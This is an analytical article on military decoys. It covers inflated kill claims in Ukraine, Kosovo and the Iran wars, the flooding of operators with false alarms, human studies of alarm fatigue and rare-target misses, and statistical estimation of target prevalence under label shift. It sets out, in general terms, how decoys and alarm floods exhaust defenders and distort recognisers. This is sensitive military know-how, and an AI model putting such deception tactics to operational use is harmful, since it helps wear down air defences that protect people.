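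A small error in the count of kills can cause a large error in the estimate of what remains. If an attacker records 90 of 100 launchers as destroyed but 9 of those were dummies, it believes 10 launchers are left when there are 19. Estimates of the remainder therefore deserve the most suspicion when an air campaign appears nearly finished.

The false kills also distort the attacker's next estimate of prevalence, which can end up too low or too high. After round one, 70 launchers and 70 dummies remain, so the true prevalence is 50%. An attacker that learns about the 70 dummies but still trusts its kill count expects 40 launchers among 110 objects, or 36%. It therefore sets its threshold too high and passes over real launchers. An attacker that relies on its strike record counts 60 launchers in 60 strikes, assumes that every launcher it finds is real, and keeps firing at dummies.

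### HIMARS, Patriots and Kosovo

By the summer of 2022, Russia claimed to have destroyed 44 HIMARS, although the United States had supplied only 16, according to *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*. At most 16 of the 44 claims, or about 36%, could have been correct. The Pentagon said all 16 were accounted for, though the Washington Post could not verify this.

Dummies may explain part of the excess. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, told the Post that Russian forces would claim a HIMARS whenever they thought they had hit one. But Russia also often exaggerated, and Ukraine's allies had supplied M270 launchers, which do a similar job and which Russian crews could have mistaken for HIMARS. Public claims are also weak evidence of what Russian planners believed, since a ministry can announce a number its own staff do not use.

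The Patriot claims raise the same difficulty. The two US officers report that Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year, while Ukraine had received seven batteries by October. They take this to show that the decoys work. But a battery consists of a radar, a generator, several launchers and other vehicles, so Russia may have counted damage to one part as the loss of a system. Ukraine does not publish how many of its Patriots still work. The officers' stronger evidence is that Russia kept hunting for Patriots after claiming to have destroyed more than Ukraine had received.

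Soon after the 1999 Kosovo war ended, the Pentagon estimated that NATO aircraft had destroyed about 120 Yugoslav tanks. A NATO team then inspected the strike sites, and that September the alliance lowered the figure to 93. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that an unpublished US Air Force study had found only 14. The counts differ partly because they depend on the standard of proof. A wreck is better evidence than a pilot's report, but the Yugoslav army could tow wrecks away before inspectors arrived.

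Walker Mills, a US Marine Corps officer writing in the Army War College's War Room, quotes an American defence official who called the extent of Yugoslavia's success with ground decoys "one of the big surprises". Mills adds that pilots in the Persian Gulf and the Balkans bombed boards and bed sheets arranged to look like tanks, and overlooked real tanks beside burning tyres. None of this shows how much of the gaps between 120, 93 and 14 was due to decoys, because pilots could also have missed, or hit trucks and other clutter.

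Kills claimed in the 1991 Gulf War are also in doubt. The Diplomat cites the Pentagon's air power survey, which found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The apparent kills could have been decoys, trucks or other objects with similar signatures.

### How many launchers Iran had left

After its short war with Iran in June 2025, Israel estimated that it had destroyed 50–60% of Iran's 200 to 250 missile launchers, or between 100 and 150. The Insider reports visual confirmation of only 60 and an alternative estimate of 20. Janes, the defence intelligence company, noticed that Israeli footage from 13 June showed the destruction of a 9P117, a launcher from the 1980s whose missiles cannot reach Israel. Iran may have left it out as bait or just not moved it. In either case, destroying a genuine launcher of this kind would raise the count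 without reducing the threat to Israel.

Estimates from the larger war that began in February 2026 varied even more. On 9 March President Trump said that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". In early April US intelligence estimated that about half of the launchers remained, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* (2026). A month later the estimate was higher: Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report in the Philadelphia Inquirer. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* also cites a Washington Post figure of 75% for the launchers.

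Decoys are one possible reason for the low early figures. According to an April New York Times report summarised in i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, many of the 11,000 targets struck were thought to have contained dummy installations. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence*, which covers the same report, states that decoys and deep caves kept analysts from establishing Iran's exact losses.

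The May report gives a different explanation and does not mention decoys. The United States was short of bombs that could penetrate underground bases, so it tried to seal many of the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. Iran then regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities. A launcher behind a blocked tunnel is only temporarily out of action, so a tally that records it as lost will be wrong once the tunnel is open. The reports do not separate this error from the effect of dummies, so the share of the false count due to decoys is unknown.

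Political claims widened the range further. AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left* reports that Trump put the remaining share at 18% in May and 21–22% in June, less than a third of the intelligence estimate. In November, after months of observation, US intelligence still put the stockpile at between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, with low confidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

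### Mistaken kills as training data

Strike footage is a natural source of training images for a recogniser, because each video comes with a label such as "launcher destroyed". If many of the objects labelled as launchers were dummies, the recogniser will tend to flag similar dummies as launchers. Its users will then record more false kills, and footage of those can go into the next training set.

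An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. If the test images come from the same strike records, the test will count a flagged dummy as a correct detection. A recogniser with a measured precision of 90% could then have a true precision of 63%, if three in ten of its "correct" detections were dummies. This danger is inferred from how such software learns rather than from a documented case in either war.

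Correct labels would have the opposite effect. Maurin, the decoy maker, hypothesises that a decoy works best when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. Hémez predicted in 2021 that automation would make good decoys more useful, since they would supply every signal that an algorithm expects and no human operator would be there to doubt them.

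### Fake decoys and untraceable percentages

Some of the best-known Iranian decoys of 2026 never existed. Videos of inflatable Iranian tanks spread widely online, along with claims that Iran had 900,000 of them. The National (2026) found that the footage was made with AI. Another popular image appeared to show a bomb crater in an aircraft painted on a runway. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, reports that the image carried an invisible watermark from one of Google's image models. The jets in it were also identical and too large for the buildings around them.

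A genuine Israeli video of a strike on an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter led to speculation that the helicopter was a decoy, but no official source has confirmed this. An analyst from Janes told The National that checking was unusually difficult because the US government had effectively told satellite companies not to publish pictures of the conflict. The intelligence reports independently describe Iranian decoys, so the fakes do not mean that Iran had none.

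Several widely repeated percentages are also doubtful. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* states that one decoy for each real target raises the survivability of forces and equipment by 40%, citing an August 2012 article by Yongsheng Kang in the newspaper China Youth Daily. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, puts the gain at "up to" 40% and cites the 2020 article in The Diplomat. But that article reports an estimate by an unnamed strategist at China's Academy of Military Science that a one-to-one ratio is equivalent to 40% more firepower. Firepower and survivability are different quantities, so the meaning of the claim changed as it passed between authors. None of the three English-language texts describes a test or calculation behind the figure.

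*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* also claims that three decoys for each real weapon raise the enemy's use of munitions by 70% and halve the damage. Its source is an article in The Business Standard, a newspaper, and the claim can't be traced further. The two figures could both be true. If each decoy drew 80% as much fire as a real weapon, 10 real weapons and 30 decoys would draw as much fire as 34 real weapons. An enemy firing 17 shots instead of 10 would then hit five real weapons instead of 10. The result would change with poorer decoys or a different supply of ammunition, so no single percentage could hold for every army. The 18% reduction in the Janus simulation is smaller, but its assumptions and number of runs are documented.

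## Flooding operators with alarms

Decoys use up people's time as well as ammunition, because someone usually has to look at an alarm before anyone shoots. False-alarm flooding means deliberately triggering more alarms than the sensing side can check or answer. Operators then check some real alarms too late or not at all. They may also start treating every alarm differently once most turn out to be false.

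### A team with too many alerts

Suppose a team can check 60 alerts an hour and receives 36, six of which are real. It checks them all. The enemy then triggers 54 more false alerts an hour, so 90 arrive and the backlog grows by 30 an hour. If the team works as fast and as accurately as before but picks alerts at random, it checks two thirds of them and, on average, leaves two of the six real ones unchecked every hour.

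After three hours, the flood has left a backlog of 90 alerts. When arrivals fall back to 36 an hour, the team has time for only 24 old alerts an hour, so it needs nearly four more hours to catch up.

A team can lose a moving target through delay alone. If it answers alerts in order of arrival, it skips none, but an alert that arrives two hours into the flood waits an hour. Suppose the real alerts are for mobile launchers that drive off after 20 minutes. Starting 40 minutes into the flood, the team reaches every launcher too late and loses all six an hour instead of two. If it took the newest alert first, it would catch about two thirds of them, because it would abandon old alerts instead of new ones.

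A smaller flood also causes delays, because alerts arrive unevenly and some checks take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and the team answers them in order:

average time from alert to answer = 1 hour / (alerts the team can clear per hour − alerts received per hour)

| Alerts received per hour | Average time to answer | Share answered after more than 20 minutes |
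|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.5 minutes | Less than 0.1% |
| 48 | 5 minutes | 2% |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 19% |
| 90 | Grows throughout the flood | All that arrive after the first 40 minutes |

With 19 extra false alerts an hour, the team still clears every alert but reaches nearly one launcher in five too late. These are long-run figures, and at 55 alerts an hour the queue would take several hours to approach them.

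A late answer also leaves a larger area to search. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be up to 1.25 kilometres away after 2.5 minutes and 6 kilometres away after 12. The circle it could be in grows from about 5 square kilometres to 113, although a launcher that must stay on roads could be in fewer places.

Even a short delay can make information less useful to soldiers. In an experiment by Defence R&D Canada, participants played an infantry soldier who had to shoot only enemy figures. They did better with an identification aid than without one. One aid showed the positions of friendly troops, but a 10-second lag in those positions substantially reduced its value. Telling participants about the lag made no difference.

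### Alarms that people stop answering

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore alarms, or answer them more slowly, after many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who expected a quarter of the alarms to be true would answer about a quarter of them. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

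Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. In the capacity example, one alert in six is real before the flood, so a person who matches answers six of the 36 alerts an hour and finds one real target on average. During the flood, one alert in 15 is real, and the same person still answers six alerts an hour but finds only 0.4 real targets on average. Six checks an hour is far below the limit of 60, so hiring more people who also match would help much less than the queueing model suggests.

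As with identical decoys, the best policy is to answer either all the alarms or none. The subjects who did one or the other could therefore have done better than the majority, provided they chose the right extreme. Real operators can often see some difference between alarms and answer the more convincing ones first, so they should lose fewer targets than this arithmetic implies.

Low precision can slow people's responses even to the alarms they do answer. In a laboratory study, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, found that people responded more slowly when fewer of the warnings were genuine. If the target moves, this delay adds to the time already lost in the queue.

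### Missing targets because they are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated airport baggage. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

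For an operator who reviews only what a recogniser flags, target prevalence equals the recogniser's precision. In the capacity example, flooding lowers it from 17% to 7%. Untrained people searching for targets at a prevalence of 10% or less can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A flood could therefore cause misses even among the alerts that the team has time to check.

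The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Prevalence may not account for the whole gap, since radiologists who know they are in a study may look more carefully.

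The rarity of each type of target may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the same holds in military settings, an operator who sees trucks all day could be especially likely to miss the one air defence radar. The game data do not prove that rarity caused the misses, because the rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see.

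### A stricter threshold or a loss of attention

The miss rate can rise even when operators are as careful as before. In the earlier example with a d′ of 2 and equal costs, a perfectly attentive operator using the best threshold for 10% prevalence would miss more than half the real targets.

A tester can tell the two explanations apart by recording false alarms as well as misses. The table first shows an operator judging an even mix, then two responses to a flood. One operator raises the threshold, while the other keeps it but stops paying attention half the time and answers "no target" to everything in those periods.

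| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, even mix | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Attentive, stricter threshold | 46% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Inattentive half the time | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

The last two operators miss almost the same share of targets, but only the inattentive one has become worse at telling targets from non-targets. Changing the instructions or the penalties for errors can move the other operator's threshold, while restoring attention requires shorter shifts, more staff or fewer alarms.

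The largest review of the experiments, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), supports the threshold explanation. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. At low prevalence, people became much less willing to report a target. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The shift was about as large in professionals as in novices.

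The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data the team needed. Most of the experiments set prevalence between 2% and 5%, so there is less evidence about a fall to 10% or 20%.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed results from 60 people who searched online for a T among Ls over 1,420 trials. A target appeared in 10% of the trials for 27 people and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and raised more false alarms. A stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms, so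 this pattern points to lost attention. On trials with a target, people in the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering.

In most of the team's analyses, prevalence explained little about the extra misses once mind wandering was accounted for. But the researchers could not assign mind wandering at random, as they did prevalence, so something else, such as tiredness or low motivation, could have caused both the wandering and the errors. The best-fitting statistical model for trials with a target also included no link between prevalence and mind wandering, which does not fit the proposed chain of causes. The team concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

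Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger threshold shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Such feedback keeps reminding people that targets are rare. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, so in their experiment the threshold should have moved less, and attention could account for more of the misses.

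Military operators are often closer to the second case. A drone crew may never learn whether the object it dismissed was a launcher. Feedback can also be wrong, as when a burning dummy is mistakenly counted as a kill.

Without feedback, people sometimes move their threshold in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted images into categories. When one category became rarer, people widened it to include more doubtful images. A flooded operator who did this would start accepting less convincing decoys as targets. In search tasks, however, withholding feedback has usually removed the strict bias without producing a lenient one.

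People also give up sooner when they rarely find anything. The leading model of visual search has one threshold for calling an object a target and another for how long to look before deciding nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects as prevalence falls. They can then miss a target without judging it at all. This danger is greater for someone scanning a wide drone image than for someone shown one flagged object at a time.

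Some misses happen because people get used to pressing "absent" and do so too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer can recover those targets. Other remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that inserting known test targets can also help, but mainly for targets of the inserted type.

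Most of these experiments tested people without an AI aid. Caruso and colleagues list AI cues among the factors that shape the low-prevalence effect but did not analyse them. A recogniser that marks suspicious spots could prevent some misses by directing the operator's eyes to them. It could also increase misses if the operator stopped checking unmarked areas.

### Soldiers using identification aids

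Soldiers' trust in an aid does not automatically match its accuracy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research on a device that helps infantry avoid shooting their own side. A laser on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target is "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

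The share of "unknown" contacts that are enemies is a precision, so it depends on who is in the area. With 50 enemies and five friends whose transponders have failed, 91% of the unknowns are enemies. If 45 civilians who also show up as unknown enter the area, the share falls to 50%.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used a simulated version to study how people respond to such changes. They calculated each participant's threshold from how often that person shot enemies and how often they shot friends. Because they had set the share of enemies and the payoffs, they could also calculate the best threshold and see whether a person relied on the aid too much or too little.

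Participants struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was. Those who trusted it more relied on it more, but their reliance did not closely follow their estimate of its reliability. When researchers told participants the aid's true reliability, the participants' trust and reliance became appropriate. In a later experiment, participants distinguished friends from enemies better when the display showed reliability as a symbol that dimmed as reliability fell. Combining reliability and identification in one display also led to more appropriate reliance.

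This is encouraging, but the experimenters knew the true reliability because they had created the mix of true and false alarms. A flooded team would need a current estimate. If its screen still showed a precision of 17% after the flood had reduced it to 7%, the display would encourage the team to trust the alarms too much.

In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 12 people in each of four rounds. Before some rounds, their instructions mentioned a general threat. In those rounds, they reported more hostile people but were not significantly better at spotting real ones. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, though this difference was marginal. A lower threshold for calling someone hostile would normally increase correct detections too, so the experiment may have been too small to measure that increase.

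### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best wartime evidence concerns civilians. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 local air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. They used location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of those connected in the country, to compare movement in the 10 minutes before each alert with movement in the 30 minutes after it.

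People moved much less after an alert by the summer than they had in the first months. The researchers checked whether this was because people had found shelter closer to home. Altitude data showed that many phones moved downwards after an alert in March and April, which suggests their owners were going to basements, but this movement had almost disappeared by July. Officials had recommended since March that people shelter behind two indoor walls, but a switch to doing so does not explain the decline, because people who were already outdoors also responded less.

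If people had stopped responding because the alerts were usually false, the decline should have been smaller where a larger share of alerts were followed by an attack. The researchers divided the alerts at the median local false-alarm rate over the previous 14 days and found a similar decline in both halves. Shorter periods gave the same result. This is evidence against the "cry wolf" effect, but it isn't decisive, because even in the half with the lower false-alarm rates, most alerts may have passed without a strike nearby. Residents could also have judged the system by national news.

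Time spent under alert, measured over a moving 21-day period, was a better predictor. In the spring, people with long and short exposure responded alike, but later the response fell further among those with long exposure. The researchers call this alert fatigue. Movement data can't show whether people were exhausted or had decided that the risk no longer justified another night in a shelter. The second explanation would mean that people still heard every alert but had changed their threshold for responding.

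Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the response to alerts prevented 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35–45% of those recorded. This is a reduction of about 26–31% from the number that would have occurred without the response. A further 8–15% of recorded casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. These estimates assume that the link between movement and casualties in the early months was causal and still applied later.

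People moved about 50% more after alerts on days when the government issued special national warnings, such as before Independence Day, than after similar alerts on other days in the same period. People nearer the front also responded more strongly than others in the same alert region. Both findings suggest that some people who ignored ordinary alerts could still respond when the danger seemed greater.

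Frontliner reports that few civilians responded to alerts for Shahed drones by 2026, but it gives no measurements. If that is right, the decline in responses continued long after the phone study ended.

Russia can trigger some alerts without attacking. Ukraine sounds a nationwide alarm when a MiG-31K takes off, because the aircraft can carry the fast Kinzhal missile. Many of these flights end without a launch, but training flights, patrols and deliberate feints all set off the same alarm, so the number of empty alarms does not prove that Russia meant to tire the public. The evidence of intent is much stronger for the drone decoys, because Operation False Target was a plan to exhaust air defences. Frontliner calls the Shaheds psychologically draining, but that describes their effect, not the purpose of the alerts.

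### Deliberate flooding in computer security

Deliberate flooding is well established in computer security. In 2001 two publicly released programs, Stick and Snot, set off large numbers of false alarms in Snort, a free intrusion detector that compares network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. An attacker could then hide a real intrusion among them. Snort's developers added a check that let it ignore traffic that wasn't part of a genuine connection. This removed the false alarms that were easiest to produce and forced attackers to imitate more of a real attack, much as a second sensor forces a decoy maker to match a target's heat as well as its shape.

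Such filters do not stop every false alarm, so analysts also rank the alerts that remain. A fixed ranking helps against accidental false alarms but can fail against an enemy who knows it. Suppose the team in the capacity example normally receives six severe alerts and 30 mild ones an hour, and always checks the severe ones first. If all 54 added alerts look severe, the team spends the whole hour checking 60 severe alerts. A real attack that triggers only a mild alert will not be checked. If the team instead picked at random from all 90 alerts, it would have a two-thirds chance of checking that alert.

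Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, look for a ranking policy that holds up against such an enemy. They assume the attacker knows the full state of the detection system and the defender's policy, and chooses the best attack against it. The defender therefore randomizes the policy, so that the attacker may know the probabilities but cannot know which alerts the defender will check on a given day.

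The team finds the policy by treating the problem as a game. Each side starts with a few strategies, and the software calculates how often it should use each one. The software then trains one neural network to find the attacker's best reply to the defender's mixture of strategies, and another to find the defender's best reply to the attacker's. It adds these replies to the list and repeats until the game is close to an equilibrium, where neither side could gain much by changing its strategy. In case studies on fraud and intrusion detection, the resulting policies were effective against attackers who adapted. Real attackers usually know less than the model assumes, which should make the defender's task easier, but they may also find kinds of attack that the model leaves out.

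An enemy can also exploit predictable rankings when they decide which targets to shoot at. If an air defence unit always engages the drones with the strongest radar echoes first, the enemy can put reflectors on its decoys and leave them off its armed drones. Choosing some targets at random would protect against this, but a commander may find that hard to justify when a missed drone could destroy a power station.

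Triggering another network alarm costs almost nothing, but Gerbera decoys cost about $2,500 each. Sustaining 54 false alarms an hour with them would cost about $135,000 an hour, or $3.2 million a day. Floods of physical decoys are therefore more likely to come in short waves, although a radio or radar deceiver that creates false echoes could raise false alarms far more cheaply.

Security software can often combine repeated alarms from one source into a single case, but an air defence crew cannot merge 50 similar radar tracks, because each could be an armed drone. A security analyst can also return to stored logs the next day and may still find the intruder in the network. By then, a launcher will have moved and a drone will have reached its target. Each hour of delay therefore usually does more harm on the battlefield, although flooding a network is cheaper.

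## Estimating how many of the objects are real

A commander who sets a threshold, or decides whether an unidentified drone is worth an interceptor, needs to estimate prevalence, the share of objects that are real targets. The sensing side can't count the real targets directly while its recogniser mislabels decoys as real, but it can estimate their share from the number of objects flagged if it knows the recogniser's error rates. Machine-learning researchers call this quantification, which means estimating how common each class is in a set of objects, even if many of the individual labels are wrong.

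### Working backwards from the alarms

The alarms are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms, so:

flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Solving for prevalence gives a formula called the adjusted count:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a recogniser with a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 flags 18% of the objects it judges, prevalence is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. The flagged share overstates prevalence because, among 1,000 objects, the 90 false alarms far outnumber the 10 missed targets.

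*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the two-class formula back at least to Gart and Buck's 1966 work. According to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), Forman described it as the adjusted count in 2008, and other machine-learning researchers rediscovered it ten years later.

The estimate has a sampling error, because the flagged share varies by chance:

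standard error = √(flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / number of objects) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 objects and 9 points with 100. Good decoys widen it. If every non-target is a decoy that the recogniser flags 60% of the time, the margin with 1,000 objects is 10 points, and getting it back to 3 would take about 11 times as many objects. If the decoys are perfect, the recogniser flags them as often as it flags targets, so the formula divides by zero and the alarms contain no information about prevalence.

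Errors in the assumed rates matter most when targets are rare. If the formula uses a false-alarm rate of 0.10 but the true rate is 0.12, it estimates a prevalence of 4.5% when only 2% of the objects are real. The estimate can also be negative. In the example, a flagged share of 8% would imply a prevalence of −2.5%, which means that chance or a change in the error rates has distorted the result.

### Several classes and repeated estimates

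*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) popularised a version for any number of classes, though earlier researchers had anticipated it. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the recogniser gives each label to objects of each class. The matrix below is an invented example.

| | Labelled target | Labelled decoy | Labelled clutter |
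|---|---|---|---|
| **Real targets** | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| **Decoys** | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| **Clutter** | 2% | 3% | 95% |

Suppose that in the field the recogniser labels 11.60% of objects as targets, 10.65% as decoys and 77.75% as clutter. Each figure is the sum of contributions from real targets, decoys and clutter, which gives three equations for the three true shares. Solving them gives 5% targets, 15% decoys and 80% clutter. A two-class calculation that ignored decoys and used the 2% false-alarm rate for clutter would have put the targets at 12%.

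Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true shares as the data grows, even if the recogniser is biased or inaccurate. The proof requires label shift, meaning that each class looks the same in the field as in testing. It also requires that every class in the field appears in the training data and that the recogniser responds differently to each class.

Another method uses the scores instead of only the labels. Saerens and colleagues made it popular in 2002, though *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) points out that Peters and Coberly had studied the same procedure in 1976. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes it, the software starts with the prevalence in the training data as its estimate and uses that to recalculate each object's probability of being real. It then takes the average of those probabilities as its new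 estimate and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

In the first example, suppose the training data contained equal numbers of targets and non-targets. A flagged object then has a 90% chance of being real and an unflagged one a 10% chance. With 18% of the objects flagged, the average probability across all objects is 24%. Recalculating with a prevalence of 24% gives 16%, and repeating this with each new estimate gives 13%, then 12%, and settles at 10%, the same as the adjusted count. With a full range of scores, the method can do better than the adjusted count, because a score of 0.99 is stronger evidence than one of 0.51. But it treats the scores as true probabilities, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains, so an overconfident recogniser will bias the result.

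*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that these two approaches still dominate the field. Its non-iterative method consistently beat the iterative approach on two standard sets of small images, but neither set contains anything like an adversary's decoy.

### Prevalence that changes over time

A larger sample reduces random error, but it includes older objects, and the share of real ones may have been different then. Suppose prevalence has been falling by one percentage point per 100 objects and is now 10%. The table shows the errors in an adjusted count that uses only the most recent objects, with the same rates of 0.90 and 0.10.

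| Objects included | Standard error | Error from out-of-date objects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5 points |

About 400 objects is a good compromise here. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for drifting data such as wireless signals. At the best sample size, the error grows as the cube root of the speed of change, and no method can improve on that rate for such data. If the mix changes eight times as fast, the best sample is a quarter of the size and the error doubles. The result assumes a known limit on how far the data can move at each step, and an army can break that limit by changing its decoys overnight.

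Mazzetto and Upfal first showed in 2023 that an estimator can also work without knowing the speed of change. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar guarantee for a method that splits a noisy series into patterns of different lengths, discards those too weak to distinguish from noise, and reconstructs the latest value from the rest. The paper proves an upper limit on the method's error that is close to the error the best sample size would give. The method works on any noisy series, so the sensing side could apply it to nightly prevalence estimates.

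Its test results depended heavily on how the series moved. On a smoothly varying series with little noise, the better of two versions had a mean squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.51 for a method that chooses its own averaging period. On a series set to 0 or 1 by coin toss, every method had an error between 0.19 and 0.31 when the noise level was unknown, while always guessing one half would have had an error of 0.25. An enemy who varies the share of decoys at random from raid to raid would produce a series more like the second.

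Other guarantees put an upper bound on "regret", the extra loss over a whole period compared with an ideal sequence of adjustments. The bound in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) rises with the total change in the class shares. *Label Shift Meets Online Learning* (2025) proves a bound whose worst-case rate no method can beat. These bounds are more useful in a hospital, where illness varies with the seasons, than in a war, where the enemy can increase the total change at will. A method can also make a disastrous error on one night and still have a low average loss over the month.

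Park, Joe and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, tested a method for adapting a recogniser when the mix of objects changes abruptly. The method adjusts the recogniser faster when its outputs differ more from the previous ones. On photographs in ten classes, its accuracy stayed between 76% and 78% whether the mix changed gradually, in waves or in sudden jumps. An older method, which averages all past estimates, was 66% accurate under gradual change and 20% accurate under random switching. The new method has no guarantee of performance, and the test did not change what the photographs in each class looked like.

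Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapted the iterative method to update after every object. Settings that made it respond faster also made it less accurate. On images in 100 classes, its estimates of the class shares were worse than those of the 2018 confusion-matrix method in all five tests with the most balanced training data, but better in four out of five with somewhat less balanced training data. Each test set had a single mix of classes, so these results do not measure how well the method follows changes in the mix.

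### How new decoys distort the estimate

Suppose the enemy replaces all its old decoys with new ones, which the recogniser flags 30% of the time instead of 10%. There is no clutter, and 2% of the objects are real. The recogniser flags 90% of real objects, so it flags 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30, or 31.2%, of all objects. The sensing side still uses the old false-alarm rate, so its adjusted estimate of the real share is (0.312 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 27%.

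At a prevalence of 27%, 76% of the alarms would be correct. In fact only 6% are. The sensing side therefore lowers its threshold or keeps firing when it should do the opposite. In general:

error in the estimate = (1 − prevalence) × (rise in false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − old false-alarm rate)

The factor in the first bracket makes the error largest when real targets are rare, which is also when a correct estimate would save the most ammunition. A larger sample narrows the margin around the estimate but does not correct it.

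Camouflage causes the opposite error. If new camouflage halves the detection rate to 0.45 and 10% of the objects are real, the recogniser flags 13.5% of them and the formula gives an estimate of 4%. An enemy who improves both its decoys and its camouflage can make the estimate too high or too low.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* why better statistics alone cannot solve the problem of an unknown class. For example, a field with 100 targets and 900 new decoys produces the same sensor data as a field with 50 targets and 950 decoys, if 50 of those decoys look exactly like targets. No calculation on that data can distinguish a prevalence of 10% from one of 5%.

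Researchers handle this by making assumptions about the new class. Liu and colleagues assume that a particular formula relates its appearance to that of the known classes, which allows the classes to overlap somewhat. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, use a second classifier to separate known classes from unknown ones. Both groups report good results in experiments, but a decoy maker has no reason to build objects that fit the formula or that the second classifier can tell apart from the known classes.

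Even without such assumptions, if the detection rate is right, prevalence cannot exceed the flagged share divided by the detection rate, which is 35% in the example. The lower limit is zero, since every alarm could be a decoy. Narrowing this range requires information from outside the recogniser.

### Inspecting what the shots hit

A defender can examine the wreckage of what it shot down. If it fired only at flagged objects, a random sample of the wrecks measures precision, which it can convert:

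prevalence = flagged share × share of inspected objects that were real / detection rate

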